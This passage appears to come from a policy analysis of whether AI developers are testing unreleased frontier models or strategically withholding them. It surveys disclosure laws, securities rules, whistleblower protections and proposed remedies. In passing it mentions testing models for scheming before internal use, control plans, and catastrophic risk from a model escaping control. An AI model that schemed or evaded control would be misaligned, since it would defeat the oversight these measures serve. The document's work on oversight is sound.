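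A company can look worse for being open. Anthropic revealed Model 2 and attracted suspicion that a silent rival with a similar model would have avoided. thezvi noted that the risk report contained much that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, and he thought better of the company for it, provided it hadn't left out the worst. An outsider comparing companies should allow for how much each one publishes. Silence is more informative where the law requires disclosure, because a company with a secret model would have to break the law to stay quiet.

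### The three main cases

The signals point in different directions for the three most discussed models of 2026.

| Model | Main signals of testing | Main signals of withholding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Drafts about preparing a release; similar general abilities went on sale once safeguards were ready | Working model sold only to chosen partners for one purpose; hacking skills still restricted | General abilities delayed for safeguards; hacking skills withheld |
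| Model 2 | Very few; Anthropic reviewed it only for internal use | Heavy use; no release plan; release tests not completed | Internal deployment without an intended release; withholding unproven |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Launch month set; failed tests; costly cancellation; version 6.2 released within weeks | No new date for 6.1; its later internal use is unknown | Routine testing |

The conclusion about Mythos Preview's hacking skills is firm because Anthropic itself has described the restriction, which has continued since the public gained access to a model with the same weights as Mythos 5. The conclusion about its general abilities is fairly firm because Fable 5 followed the promised safeguards so closely. There is more doubt about why Anthropic decided never to sell Mythos Preview itself. The leaked remarks about the model's cost make it more believable that Anthropic couldn't afford a general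 release in April, in which case it wasn't strategically withholding the model as a whole.

Model 2 was clearly not in routine pre-release testing in August, but it is still unclear whether Anthropic was withholding it. Thezvi thought the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 was a reason to hold back such a model. If few customers wanted a large, expensive model, Anthropic may have had little to gain from selling another one. Evidence that managers considered a launch and rejected it to protect the company's lead would change this assessment, but higher test scores or more reports of heavy use would not.

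The verdict on OpenAI's decision to cancel the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is firm, because the cancellation followed bad results and OpenAI soon released another version. The verdict doesn't cover what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 afterwards.

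## What companies must disclose, and what they have promised

A dated record of a release decision would usually show whether a company was testing a model or withholding it, but outsiders rarely see one. Governments have begun to require reports on models that companies use internally. These rules mainly concern how dangerous a model is, so a company can often comply without explaining why it hasn't released the model.

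### California's law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full by AGORA, treats outside and internal use separately. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card is enough. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

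The law therefore separates testing from use, but only for people outside the company. If a bank scans its software with a restricted model, the developer has deployed the model and must publish a report, even though the public can't buy the model. The developer doesn't have to publish a report if an outside evaluator studies the model for weeks, or if its own employees use the model for everything they do.

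Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. Amendments to the bill removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to a California Legislature analysis.

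The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An official reading the summaries may learn that a strong internal model exists and what the company fears it could do. The law doesn't require the company to disclose when employees started using the model or whether the company plans to sell it. A company that withheld a valuable but fairly harmless model would have little to report.

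SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might break this rule by blaming a delay on safety tests when it had already finished them and decided to withhold the model. Giving no reason would carry less legal risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

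### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law but gives the regulator more power. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and report on internal use at least every three months, unless the office agrees to less frequent reports.

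The New York office can also consider extra reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to ask companies when their employees first used a model, without needing a new law.

Starting in 2028 at the earliest, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires developers' safety frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, so an auditor could discover that staff had used a model before the company completed its promised review. However, a company could pass every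 audit while withholding a finished model for years.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper explain that the AI Act covers systems a company puts into service for its "own use". One of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, also treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. The act would then cover most models that employees rely on, though the paper describes the key boundaries as untested.

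Companies that sign the EU's code of practice write detailed Model Reports for regulators when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal system, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the recital, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company would seem to have to write a Model Report too.

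| Law | What triggers a report on internal use | Who receives it | How often | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Starts 1 January 2027 |
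| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, putting a system into service for the company's own use | EU regulators | When capabilities change materially, and after serious incidents | In force |

The recipient in the Illinois entries comes from Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the schedule from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the starting date from Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

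None of these laws broadly exempts corporate research. California's has no general research exemption. New York's exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as the research consortium Empire AI. Skadden says Illinois' act generally tracks those two laws. The EU exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers a model built to study AI safety but not one that a company uses to speed up its commercial development.

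### Where research ends and use begins

California and New York require a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company depends on the results.

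Anthropic described its use of Model 2 as heavy, so it could hardly deny that the use was extensive. The initial period when OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to some staff is harder to classify. A company could call three months of everyday coding a trial, and a regulator would find little in the statute's wording to dispute that.

There may also be no clear date when research turns into use, because employees can come to rely on an experimental model gradually while engineers keep changing it. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's own definition of a material change. The next quarterly summary need not include the underlying test data, so a regulator could miss the difference.

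A regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists, and an internal model draws none of the customer complaints, reviews or outside tests that a released one does. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examine, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. But its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use a model internally for years without being subject to the ban.

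### Proposed remedies

Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a model does. A company would have to report a model once the company relied on it for important work, gave it access to sensitive systems or ran it with reduced safeguards. Reliance is a good way to tell routine testing from strategic withholding, because a company can evaluate a model without depending on it. But regulators would have to trust the company's account of how much it depended on the model.

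A reporting threshold based on total inference computing, the computing a model uses to produce answers, would be easier to check. Suppose a company needs 50 billion tokens to test a model, and the law requires a report at 200 billion. If 4,000 employees each use 5 million tokens a day, the company would reach the threshold in 10 days, while a company that only ran the tests would never reach it. The date of crossing would roughly mark when employees began using the model for their work. However, a very large testing programme could also cross the threshold, and a few researchers doing extremely valuable work might stay below it.

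Stix and colleagues proposed a different approach in April 2025, and addressed it to companies. They want each company to do five things:

- Test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want, before staff use the model, and plan how to control it.
- Set rules for who may use an internal model and under what conditions.
- Create a technical team and an overseeing board to supervise internal deployment.
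- Write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies.
- Prepare emergency plans with governments.

A system card written before internal deployment would help date the first use, and the rules for users could show what the company wanted the model for. Neither would explain why the model was still unreleased a year later unless someone had to update them. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy or better security in exchange for information, which might persuade a company to disclose more than the law requires.

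Stronger penalties would help as well. Kwon and Casper mention fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, and a ban on new outside deployments until a company meets its internal duties. The ban would hurt a company that wants to sell models, but it would have less effect on one that had already decided to keep them to itself.

### The case against disclosure

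Rivals can profit from knowing a company's launch plans. If OpenAI knew that Anthropic would release a model in six weeks, it could cut prices or launch first. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets, but note that regulators in other high-risk industries can check confidential information without publishing it. The same arrangement could protect AI companies' plans, although everyone else would depend on what the regulators chose to reveal.

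Disclosure can also make theft easier. An internal model that automates research may be more valuable than any model on sale, and foreign governments may try to steal it. Publishing a list of such models and their best abilities would help thieves choose a target. This risk is a strong reason to keep technical details private, but a weaker reason to hide how long staff have used a model or whether a release is planned, since neither fact helps anyone break in.

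If developers had to report every checkpoint and exploratory version, officials would struggle to find the few that mattered. Kwon and Casper also warn that a poorly drawn reporting rule could discourage useful research. Requiring a report only after staff had relied on a model for, say, a month would exclude most experiments. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered only two internal models, which suggests that the number left to report could be manageable.

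### Risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's risk reports already include information that a law could require. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic said it expected to publish a new report every three to six months. It also said that staff had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before customers did, as with its other frontier models.

The August report covered the period up to 15 July and came out 30 days later. If the next report covers six months and has the same delay, a model that employees began using on 16 July would first appear in it seven months later. GPT-4 was released about that long after its training ended.

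A candid report can also be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure disclosed in the August report. For about 11 months, Anthropic had not run its biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in the February report, and it later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It reviewed flagged conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

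Managers know whether they have a release plan, so ignorance is a smaller problem than redaction when companies disclose these plans. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic said it had removed some text because it could help people misuse a model, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and would not benefit the public enough to justify publishing it. Evidence that a company was withholding a model to protect its lead would probably count as commercially sensitive.

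An outsider who reads the redacted text can reduce this problem. METR saw everything removed from the 2025 pilot, and Anthropic asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic promised similar access to some outside reviewers in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of the February report and found no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence. METR recommended surveying more employees about their use of internal models and giving them more detailed answer choices.

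Better surveys could help show whether staff were testing a model or depending on it. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's argument about danger, and a model can be safe and finished but still unreleased. A reviewer could determine why a model was unreleased only if the company also shared its launch plans and the records of any decision to drop them.

For the August report, Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft. The review criticised the complete removal of one incident that was informative about the model's alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called these criticisms fair. The experiment is interesting, but the model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because Anthropic built it and chose what it could read. The Next Web notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust,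 a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, could demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so by August.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and Goodfire put part of that idea into practice.

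An evaluator working inside a company could notice that a model had passed its tests months ago and that nobody was preparing to sell it. Whether the public heard about this would depend on what the evaluator could see and publish. An agreement limited to the safety of training might cover the model's behaviour in detail but not the company's commercial plans.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might learn why a company had delayed a model, but outsiders could not use the accord to force the company to explain the delay.

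### What investors may learn

Securities law can force a company to reveal plans that an AI safety law doesn't cover. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

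Release timing could easily matter to Anthropic's investors, because most of its revenue comes from recent models and it stressed the need for frequent releases in a draft of its prospectus. If executives had already decided to stop selling their best models, describing that need without mentioning the decision could mislead investors. Anthropic is less likely to have to disclose a debate among employees or a single exploratory model like Model 2, whose lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index was small.

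A company can try to satisfy this duty with a broad warning that it may delay or restrict its products, but investors learn nothing about a particular model from such a warning. The warning can also backfire, because some courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened.

The rules for later statements give companies another reason to be brief. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the misleading-statements provision of the main federal anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. A company therefore takes less risk under this provision by never mentioning an unreleased model than by explaining it incompletely, and lawyers may well advise executives to say nothing.

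Companies also limit their public statements during the quiet period around a share offering, so that regulators don't treat publicity as an attempt to sell shares outside the prospectus. Anthropic's quiet period reportedly ends on 14 December 2026. A company can usually still publish the factual information it normally gives customers, so a system card is easier to justify than an interview about a powerful model that isn't for sale.

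An outsider should therefore read less into Anthropic's silence about a particular model before that date. But the company has still discussed AI policy during the quiet period, since Amodei published a long essay on 30 November. The quiet period would be a weak justification for continued silence in the new year.

### Employees who report concerns

Employees may be the only people who can show that a company's explanation is false. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's AI safety rules. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. In court, an employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have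 acted the same way without the report.

But the law's special whistleblower protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales manager who learns that executives cancelled a launch to protect the company's lead would not qualify. The cancellation might not be reportable either, since it doesn't necessarily create a danger or break a safety rule. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but a lawful business decision is not a violation.

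SB 53's main protections also did not cover the people who spoke to Mills about unreleased models if they reported only to a journalist. Contractors have less protection too, because amendments removed them from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to the California Legislature analysis. This is a notable gap because tens of thousands of contractors can have access to a developer's models.

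Illinois requires each large developer to run an internal process for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. California's SB 53 already requires the same thing, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirement as an improvement on it. Illinois employees can also use a hotline run by the state attorney general. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

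Securities law may help in cases that these acts do not cover. A federal rule prohibits companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee could report to the Commission if executives told investors that a model was unfinished when they had decided to withhold it.

### Four facts worth disclosing

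A company could supply the most useful information in a few lines for each unreleased model that its staff rely on:

- The date when employees first used the model for work other than testing it. Outsiders could then tell a wait of three weeks from one of nine months.
- The purposes of that use, and whether anyone is also preparing a release.
- The release condition, or a plain statement that there isn't one. It should be specific enough for an outsider or a regulator to tell whether the model has met it.
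- The reason for any delay, such as a failed test, a missing safeguard, a shortage of chips, a government request or a wish to protect the company's lead.

Anthropic has disclosed what it uses Model 2 for and that it has no plan to release it, but not whether it ever considered selling the model and decided against it. A dated statement of why it has no release plan would do more to settle the question than another test score.

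The reason is the easiest of the four facts to misstate, so it is most useful when a company has to update it. Suppose a company reports in March that its staff have started using a model, and that it will release the model once a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests. In June the classifier passes, but the company now blames the delay on a shortage of chips. In September a new data centre opens and the model still isn't on sale. Both explanations were believable at the time, but by September a regulator with all three reports would have good grounds to ask whether the company still intended to release the model.
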